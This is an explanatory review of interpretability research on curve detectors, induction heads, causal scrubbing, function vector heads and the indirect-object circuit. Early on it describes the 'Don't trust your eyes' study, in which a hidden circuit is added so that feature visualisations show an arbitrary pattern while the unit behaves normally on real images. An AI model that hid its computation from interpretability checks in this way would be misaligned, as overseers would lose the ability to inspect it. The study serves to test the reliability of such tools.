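The 2020 group treated feature visualisation as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire. Several experiments have since tested what people learn from these pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing.

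This task only tests whether people can recognise what goes with a high activation. Feature visualisation is supposed to have the advantage of isolating the cause, so Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants which of two patches of a photograph would affect the unit more if covered. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time with feature visualisations and 60% of the time with no reference images. Reference photographs helped about as much as the visualisations.

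In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks with misleading feature visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguishes natural images from the artificial ones that arise during feature visualisation, and makes a unit behave differently on each. The visualisation can then show an arbitrary pattern while the unit responds to photographs as usual. They also found that unmodified networks process visualisations very differently from natural images.

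For curve detectors, these results weaken the argument that an optimised picture full of curves shows what makes a neuron fire on photographs. They also affect the attribution pictures, which the group made by the same kind of optimisation, and to some extent the reading of weights, which relies on visualisations to label neurons. They do not affect the photographs sampled from the whole range of activations, the drawn curves, the rotated photographs, or the comparison with the hand-built network. A hidden circuit like the one Geirhos and colleagues added would also have to fit into the few layers below 3b, where the group inspected the weights. It is hard to see how ten neurons could pass all of those tests without detecting curves.

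### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Upheld | Drawn curves and the weights support it without feature visualisation |
| Generality | Upheld for orientation and radius | The evidence on colour and texture is still that of 2020 |
| Purity | Largely untested | Autoencoder features that match the neurons fit the claim, but do not rule out a rare second stimulus |
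| Family | Qualified | The ten neurons leave gaps, which combinations of neurons help to fill |
| The neuron as the unit | Qualified | One block describes the family more simply, but the network still computes with neurons |
| Universality | Qualified | Curve features appear in a transformer, but the group's comparison of models is missing |

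## How an induction head works

As in the work on curve detectors, Elhage and colleagues started from the weights. They trained transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, then multiplied the weight matrices together until each product described a relation between tokens. In the two-layer models, they found induction heads and worked out the algorithm they implement.

The usual notation for the rule is [A][B] ... [A] → [B], where the letters stand for any tokens. For example, a model might split the name "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, an induction head at a later "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the logit for "ley". If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

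The rule doesn't depend on which tokens usually go together. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right tokens.

### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer reads only the starting vectors of the tokens. The vector at B's position contains no information about which token came before B.

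Induction should predict B after the sequence A B C A and C after A C B A. From the final A, a first-layer head scores each token by its identity, so B's score is the same in both sequences, and so is C's. The head therefore adds the same amounts to the logits both times. A head that always attends two tokens back would get both cases right, but it would fail on repeats of any other length.

One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the logit of whatever token they attended to, and they attended to tokens that could plausibly come next. Because the QK and OV circuits work separately, a head that makes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must also make the mistakes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

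Elhage and colleagues found a special case that resembles induction in one-layer models. Their tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in these models attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only because the weights already store the link between those particular tokens.

### Two heads in sequence

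In a two-layer model, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The stream at B's position then contains both B and a record that A came before it. The induction head in the second layer attends from the later A to B's position, because the record there matches the current token, and copies B to the output.

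In the mechanism of Elhage and colleagues, the induction head searches for where a token appeared earlier, while the previous-token head reads only from one place back. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, a chapter for a course on neural networks, instead describe the previous-token head as doing this search.

Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the starting vectors of the two tokens, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore the other first-layer heads, the induction head's score for attending from the later A to B is

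$$e_A^{\top} W_{QK}\left(e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A\right) = e_A^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_B + e_A^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A$$

The first term on the right compares the current token, A, with B, which is the only comparison a head in a one-layer model could make. The second term compares A with the token before B. If $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives high scores when these two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier A.

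In attention, a query is the vector a position searches with, and a key is a vector the query is compared against. Here the earlier head changes the key, so Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition, an earlier head changes the query, and in V-composition, it changes the information the later head copies. V-composition had little effect on the loss of the two-layer model they analysed.

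### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is A B C A, and the induction head's score is 5 at B's position and 0 at the other three, which include the final A itself. The model turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the attention to B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

Each of the other positions gets about 0.007. Now suppose that the OV circuit raises the logit of an attended token by 4 times the attention it receives:

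| Token | Total attention | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.980 | +3.92 |
| A (two positions) | 0.013 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.007 | +0.03 |

The head raises B's logit by 3.89 more than C's, which multiplies the odds of B over C by about 49.

The match has to be stronger in longer texts. With 499 other positions instead of three, a score of 5 would give B only 23% of the attention, and the head would need a score of about 10 to reach 98% again. Copying also has to be stronger if nothing else in the model narrows down the candidates. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary started out equally likely, adding 3.92 to B's logit would give it a probability of only 0.1%. Reaching 98% would take a copying strength of about 15 instead of 4.

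### A second route through positions

Models like GPT-2 can form an induction head in another way. They add a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, so their heads can pass on positions as well as tokens. Elhage and colleagues call algorithms of this kind pointer arithmetic, by analogy with programs that calculate the address of a stored value.

In this version, a head in an early layer attends from the later A to the earlier A and copies its position, say position 1. A head in a later layer uses that position to form a query that matches position 2, where B is. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's query. Shifting by one place is simple if the position vectors follow sine waves, because the weights can then do it with a rotation.

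Researchers have reported this route in GPT-2, where induction heads also provide position signals in the indirect-object circuit. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained couldn't use it, because position affects their queries and keys but never enters the residual stream. The same is true of models with rotary attention, a popular way of handling position. Both routes end with a head that attends to B and copies it, so we can't tell which one a model uses from the final head's attention and output alone.

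### Two definitions

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads from their weights. The matrices that relate tokens to tokens have about 2.5 billion entries each, so the group summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while a matrix that copies should have mostly positive ones. The matching matrix in an induction head's QK circuit should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the group plotted all the heads by how positive both sets of eigenvalues were, the induction heads were all in the corner where both were most positive.

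This measure can be wrong about individual tokens. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens, where each column shows how attending to one token changes the two logits:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are positive, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. Elhage and colleagues say positive eigenvalues show something like copying "on average". They also found heads in larger models that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, and it is not obvious whether these should count as copying heads. A search for K-composition through a previous-token head would also miss induction heads that use pointer arithmetic.

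Analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural definition. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and require two things of a head:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens that came after the current token or after a similar recent sequence.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

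This test works on a model of any size, but it doesn't show how the head finds the right position. It could also miss a head that matches words with similar meanings but does badly on random tokens. And a head that passes may do quite different things on ordinary text, which mattered when researchers tested the explanation as a whole.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a stricter test for explanations of this kind. Researchers first specify which information each part of the model uses, and therefore which information should make no difference. The method then replaces everything that should make no difference at once, using activations from other texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

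In the simple account of induction, the query depends only on the current token, so the researchers computed the first layer's contribution to the query on an unrelated text. They did the same for the claims that the key comes only from the previous-token head and that the copied value comes only from the attended token.

They reported the details in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, and two of the second-layer heads looked like induction heads. The test used web text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads ran on unrelated text. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this difference that it recovers, where $L$ is the loss after scrubbing:

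$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The simple account recovered 35%, and the researchers then looked for what it had left out. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. Matching on the last three tokens instead of one also helped. Three other first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, and the previous-token head behaves differently around quotation marks, full stops and a few short words.

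| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Match on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat the three copy-attending heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
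| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The last two versions are better explanations than the 91% version, which scores slightly higher because it specifies less about what the four heads do.

In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 0.36, and the combined score is 35%. The errors in the three parts therefore seem to compound, so the overall score is low even though two of the parts did well. The weakest part was the claim about the query. K-composition with the previous-token head, the central idea of the mechanism, did considerably better.

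The score is also low because the researchers measured the loss on the token that actually came next, whether or not induction would predict it, and they thought the heads were probably doing other things as well. The 35% is some evidence against the idea that these heads use the simple mechanism alone, but it doesn't mean that the mechanism accounts for only a third of literal copying. Elhage and colleagues had meanwhile found a software bug in their diagram of how heads compose. The corrected version showed that two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

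It is less clear how good a score of 89% is. A member of the Redwood team later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and said that results like these had led the team to give up interpretability research. The method can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out a part of the model that suppresses the behaviour, because scrubbing that part away can raise the score.

The two-head account is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the pair of heads as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model. This reasonably explains how the model can copy a repeated token, but the scrubbing results show that it leaves out much of what determines where the heads attend.

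### How the head forms in training

An induction head has nothing to match until there is a working previous-token head, whose output is of little use until a later head reads it. Why the pair forms at all is puzzling, because training proceeds by small adjustments that lower the loss. Induction heads usually appear during a sudden drop in the loss, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change and connect to in-context learning.

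Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so to label the third image reliably, the model had to find the matching character and copy its label. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads appeared, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

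Reddy (2023) had studied the formation of these heads by tracking measurements of the model's activations during training. Singh and colleagues point out that this only gives correlations. They instead used clamping, which means fixing one part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training and watching how the model learns the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together:

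1. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
2. The induction head matches its query to the right key.
3. The induction head copies the label to the output.

The loss fell smoothly when the model had to learn only the copying, and nearly smoothly when it had to learn only the matching. When more than one part was left to learn, the loss still dropped suddenly. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on the first two parts and assumed that copying was easy.

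A toy model shows why parts that depend on each other produce a plateau followed by a drop. Suppose training has to make the product of three numbers equal 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is about 0.01, because changing $a$ has little effect while $b$ and $c$ are small. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. Progress is therefore slow until all three numbers have grown a little, then speeds up quickly.

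The three parts also explain why some datasets delay the drop. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn but not copying, while more labels made copying slower to learn but not matching.

Singh and colleagues found a good deal of redundancy in the trained network. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven together also reached about 98%. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, although several performed well alone.

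These were tiny models on an artificial task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) simplifies the problem further and analyzes it mathematically, with three learnable parameters. Under its assumptions, the parameters always emerge in the same order, and the time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

Studies of language models suggest that the sudden drop doesn't need a sudden change in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when moved into the period of the drop. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in that period hidden.

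The heads that perform induction can also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three language models with about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early in all of them (after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B), and most of the final induction heads were in place within roughly the first 1% of training. But some of the strongest early heads later stopped performing induction. In one model, the selectivity scores of the two leading heads fell from 165 and 156 when they formed to 3 and 1 at the end of training. A circuit diagram of a finished model may therefore leave out the heads that first performed induction.

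### From weights to behaviour

Researchers learned from the induction case to derive an algorithm from the weights and then check it against behaviour. Elhage and colleagues considered whether their use of this method was circular, since they had selected heads with strong K-composition and then used the K-composition term as evidence. They answered that strong composition does not imply positive eigenvalues, and that their selection did not require the OV circuits to copy. They also tested the algorithm on repeated random tokens, which are quite unlike the training data.

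In large models, Olsson and colleagues had to identify induction heads by their behaviour, and they argued that the mechanism was probably the same as in small models. Researchers can use this behavioural test to look for induction heads in almost any transformer, but it does not explain how a head's weights produce the behaviour.

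## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models. The behavioural test does not measure how much the heads matter in such models.

Literal copying could hardly account for most of a model's in-context learning, so the hypothesis also covers a looser rule, $[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$, in which $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$. For example, if $A^*$ and $B^*$ are neighbouring words in an English sentence and $A$ is the French for $A^*$, a head following this rule would predict the French for $B^*$. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect", and graded it separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it.

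### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different things. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a handful of examples of a task and the model has to carry on. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", for instance, it should answer "Lima". Brown and colleagues drew attention to this ability in their 2020 paper on GPT-3. The other is the general fall in loss as a text goes on. Olsson and colleagues chose this second meaning because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Their in-context learning score is

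$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token of a text. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. The score is negative if context helps, but Olsson and colleagues usually quote its size without the sign. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

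A result on one measure may not hold on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the tokens around position 500 continue a phrase from earlier in the text, and that copying lowers the loss on each of them by 2 nats. Copying alone then produces a score of 0.4. But copying does not help the model complete "Peru:" with "Lima", because "Lima" has not appeared in the prompt. A few-shot prompt may also be only about 50 tokens long, in which case the model has learned the task before the point from which the score is measured.

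Olsson and colleagues found that the score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model predicts tokens better at every position. Most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens. Calculating the score from other token positions made little difference. The score therefore does not measure whatever large models can learn from examples that tiny ones can't.

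### Evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments, and the first two come from watching models train. They saved snapshots of 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

The first argument that induction heads explain in-context learning is that they form at the same time as it improves. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the in-context learning score rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stays there. Induction heads form in the same period, and the loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, show no such change.

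Predictions of individual tokens change as we would expect if the model were copying earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, models become much better at predicting the "leys" in "The Dursleys" during this window. They also become worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The new mistake is stronger evidence of copying than the improvement is, since a general improvement in the model would not produce it.

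Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution:

- They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there.
- Both changes could have a common cause. At this point models may learn to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads possible but also other mechanisms.
- A constant score can hide a change of mechanism. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and the same improvement is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

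They therefore thought the argument was stronger for the moment when the score rises than for the finished model.

For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that a single layer is enough for induction. In the "smeared key" models, each head can mix in the previous key:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.5, the key at B's position is half B's own key and half A's. When A appears again, it can attend to B's position by matching A's half of the key, without any previous-token head.

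With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This partly answers the worry about a common cause. A one-layer model has no second layer to use the first layer's output, so access to the previous token must have been enough. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large rise in the score. Larger models could still have other mechanisms.

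### Removing heads

The third argument is the strongest where it applies. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one attention head at one point in training. They did this only in small models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

For each ablation, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" first ran the model normally and recorded where every head attended. It then ran the model again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing the other heads to attend where they had before. This leaves out any effect the ablated head has on where later heads attend. A previous-token head matters mainly because it guides an induction head's attention, so the method largely misses its contribution.

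In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggested that when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, context can help with more tokens. This is another weakness of the score, since damaging a model can raise the score.

The ablation results are harder to interpret in small models with MLP layers. An MLP layer might use two heads but work with either one alone, so removing one seems harmless. Or removing a head might disrupt some neurons even though the head did nothing useful for them. Olsson and colleagues considered these ablations good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that they account for most of it.

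### From copying to translation

The fourth argument rests on examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass the test on random tokens and also do something more abstract. One such head helps with translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs.

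Another head matches patterns. The researchers gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had spread its attention evenly over all earlier lines.

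These heads don't all copy equally well. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally, although it scored 0.85 for prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the translation head's output. They picked the examples by hand and claimed only that the examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible.

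The fifth argument is about the mechanism. Induction is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which relies on the most similar earlier case. Such methods improve with more data, so induction heads should get more useful as a text gets longer. If the vectors that a head compares represent meanings, it could also match words that are similar but not identical.

The sixth argument is that small and large models look much the same on all these measurements, so the simplest explanation is that they work the same way. Olsson and colleagues also raised the main objection, which is that large models have more heads and could form other combinations of them during the same window. Above some size, those combinations might contribute more than induction heads do.

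### A graded case

Olsson and colleagues summed up the strength of their evidence in a table:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

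The hypothesis was about large models, but the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is only correlational. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates this evidence "medium", which seems generous given the few training snapshots and the lack of ablations.

Still, the table is a good example of the standard of evidence researchers learned from this work. The group studying curve detectors could keep testing one neuron until little doubt remained. Olsson and colleagues could not do the same for a claim as broad as one about most of what large models learn from context, so they built a circumstantial case, graded each part of it and stated the confounds. They said they wanted to make it normal to report such evidence before it is conclusive.

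Later readers did not always keep the distinctions between stronger and weaker evidence. By 2025, many researchers regarded induction heads as the key mechanism for few-shot learning, which the in-context learning score does not measure.

### Function vectors

In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently described what looked like a different mechanism. While a model reads examples of a task, some of its attention heads output vectors that seem to represent the task. A researcher can add up these outputs and insert the sum, called a function vector, while the model reads a prompt without useful examples. The model then often performs the task.

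To find the heads responsible, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, giving prompts like "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. The head's function vector score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

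Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the probability of "Lima" rises from 5% to 20%, the head's score is 0.15.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its function vector score and by its induction score, which is based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and took the top 2% by each score. These two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores were related. In most of the models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and a typical induction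 head ranked similarly high by function vector score.

They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to select the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

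Because the two scores are related, some of the damage from removing induction heads could have come from heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they kept any that were also among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The difference grew with model size, whereas in the smallest model the two kinds of head had mattered about equally.

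The results were different for the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt thought their conclusion differed from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. In their models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This doesn't fit well with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but the clearest of those effects were in models without MLP layers, and all 12 of Yin and Steinhardt's models have them.

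The finding about function vector heads follows partly from how Yin and Steinhardt chose them. They picked heads that affect few-shot answers, so it is not surprising that removing those heads affects few-shot answers on other tasks. Large models do nearly as well without heads that only perform induction, which is more informative. Induction could still be part of few-shot learning, because the function vector score measures what a head's output does and not how the head computes it, so a function vector head might find its information by a search much like an induction head's.

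### Induction heads as precursors

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven Pythia models, open models with published training snapshots. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

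They conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, models learn the simpler induction mechanism first, it helps them learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and some heads then switch from the first to the second. This could explain why some of the early heads in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* later stopped performing induction. It would also fit the timing of few-shot accuracy, which begins to improve when induction heads appear and keeps improving long afterwards.

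Yin and Steinhardt also considered that these heads may do several jobs at once, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations count against this, since removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But the first conjecture doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggested preventing induction heads from forming during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that induction heads often come before function vector heads, but not that they are needed for function vector heads to develop.

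### Abstract relatives of the induction head

Some researchers have looked for heads that follow the looser rule, in which the model matches something more abstract than tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B on short sequences that follow an ABA or ABB pattern. After "lamp river lamp" and "stone fork stone", for example, the model should complete "cloud door" with "cloud". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which ones usually go together. It was right 95% of the time after two examples.

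The researchers needed to know whether a head carries the answer itself or its place in the pattern. Shortened to one example each, their test compares these prompts:

- "lamp river lamp, stone fork", which follows ABA, so the answer is "stone".
- "river lamp lamp, fork stone", which follows ABB, so the answer is also "stone".

Yang and colleagues copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay "stone" if the head carries the word, but change to "fork" if it carries an instruction to repeat the second item. Some heads in the middle layers pushed the model towards "fork", and the researchers called these symbolic induction heads. When they removed the highest-scoring ones, the probability of the right answer quickly fell close to zero.

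Symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads in the original sense. Across all the model's heads, the symbolic score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues used, but 0.82 with the function vector score. Yang and colleagues concluded that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same, and that we can think of a function vector as the result of induction over abstract variables. This result comes from one task in one model, and the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words. But it suggests that induction and function vectors may not be competing explanations of in-context learning.

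In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums with answers that were one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". A model that has learned from these examples should answer "3+3=" with 7. In Gemma-2 9B, they traced this behaviour to another circuit that resembles the standard pair of heads. Earlier heads attend from each wrong answer to the equals sign before it. Later heads attend from the final equals sign to those answers and add the "+1" to the output.

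Ye and colleagues call the later heads function induction heads, because they carry over a function where an ordinary induction head would copy a token. Each contributes only part of the "+1". For example, one promotes the number above the ordinary answer, and another suppresses the number below it. Given 16 examples, the complete model answered 86% of the altered sums as intended. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, that figure fell to zero, and the model gave the correct ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

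In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in layers 29 to 31, while the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues had reported were all before layer 20. So a model doesn't seem to use one set of abstract induction heads for every task. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model uses the later heads when a task has a second step, such as adding one after finding the sum.

Function vectors are also less abstract than their name suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, such as "opposite of", from prompts in different formats. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

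In one test, the researchers inserted "opposite of" vectors into Llama 3.1 70B as it was about to respond to "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples mostly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice examples raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. This shows that the heads' output combines the task with the form the answer should take. Patching between formats still identified the same heads, so the result doesn't undermine their causal role.

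### Evidence for an essential role

Other researchers have found that ordinary induction heads do matter for few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) call them "an essential mechanism for pattern matching in in-context learning" in their title. According to Yin and Steinhardt, Crosbie and Shutova and Bansal and colleagues (2023), who studied a 66-billion-parameter model, both found that removing induction heads significantly lowers few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found the same before they introduced their exclusions, and they think the earlier studies attributed the effects of heads that do both jobs to induction heads. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether such a head helps because of its induction behaviour or in spite of it.

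The importance of induction heads probably also depends on the kind of task. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, in seven Llama and Gemma models. It found that examples improve accuracy mainly by aligning the model's internal vectors with the directions for the possible labels, and that induction heads contribute to this in the middle and later layers. A head that copies labels can be useful in classification because the right label has usually appeared in the examples already. When the task is to name a country's capital, the examples normally don't contain the right answer, so a head can't copy it from them.

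### Which version of the claim survives

The two-head mechanism is well supported in the small models where researchers could read the weights. The role of induction heads in copying is also well supported, and people outside Anthropic have observed it too. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom Lieberum reported heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that pass the behavioural test. When a paragraph is repeated, these heads attend from almost every token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first.

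The evidence supports a smaller role for induction heads in few-shot tasks. They may help when the answer is somewhere in the prompt, and they may help other heads develop. But in the models above a billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested, heads that only perform induction contributed little to few-shot performance.

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning holds up only for small models without MLP layers, and only on the loss-based score. None of these studies shows it for large models on either measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect the loss more than function vector heads do, but this comparison doesn't establish that either kind of head accounts for most in-context learning.

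We could defend the claim by counting symbolic and function induction as forms of induction, since the original hypothesis included circuits with a similar mechanism. But Olsson and colleagues' examples were persuasive because the same heads that translated and matched patterns also copied random tokens. In Llama3-70B, mostly different heads perform abstract induction, so finding the heads that copy random tokens does not identify the ones that learn the rule.

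## How the indirect-object circuit was found in GPT-2 small

Researchers studying induction heads started with one kind of component and asked how much of a model's behaviour it explains. Wang and colleagues instead started with one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small and searched the model's 144 attention heads for the ones that produce it. They found induction heads among them, but in a different role from the one Elhage and colleagues had described.

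### The task and the proposed algorithm

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO), the person who receives something. John is the subject (S), and his name appears twice. Wang and colleagues call the two occurrences S1 and S2. They use END for the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

The sentences in "Interpretability in the Wild" came from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". A program filled the gaps at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. Each template has one version that mentions the indirect object first and another that mentions the subject first, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the name in the same position.

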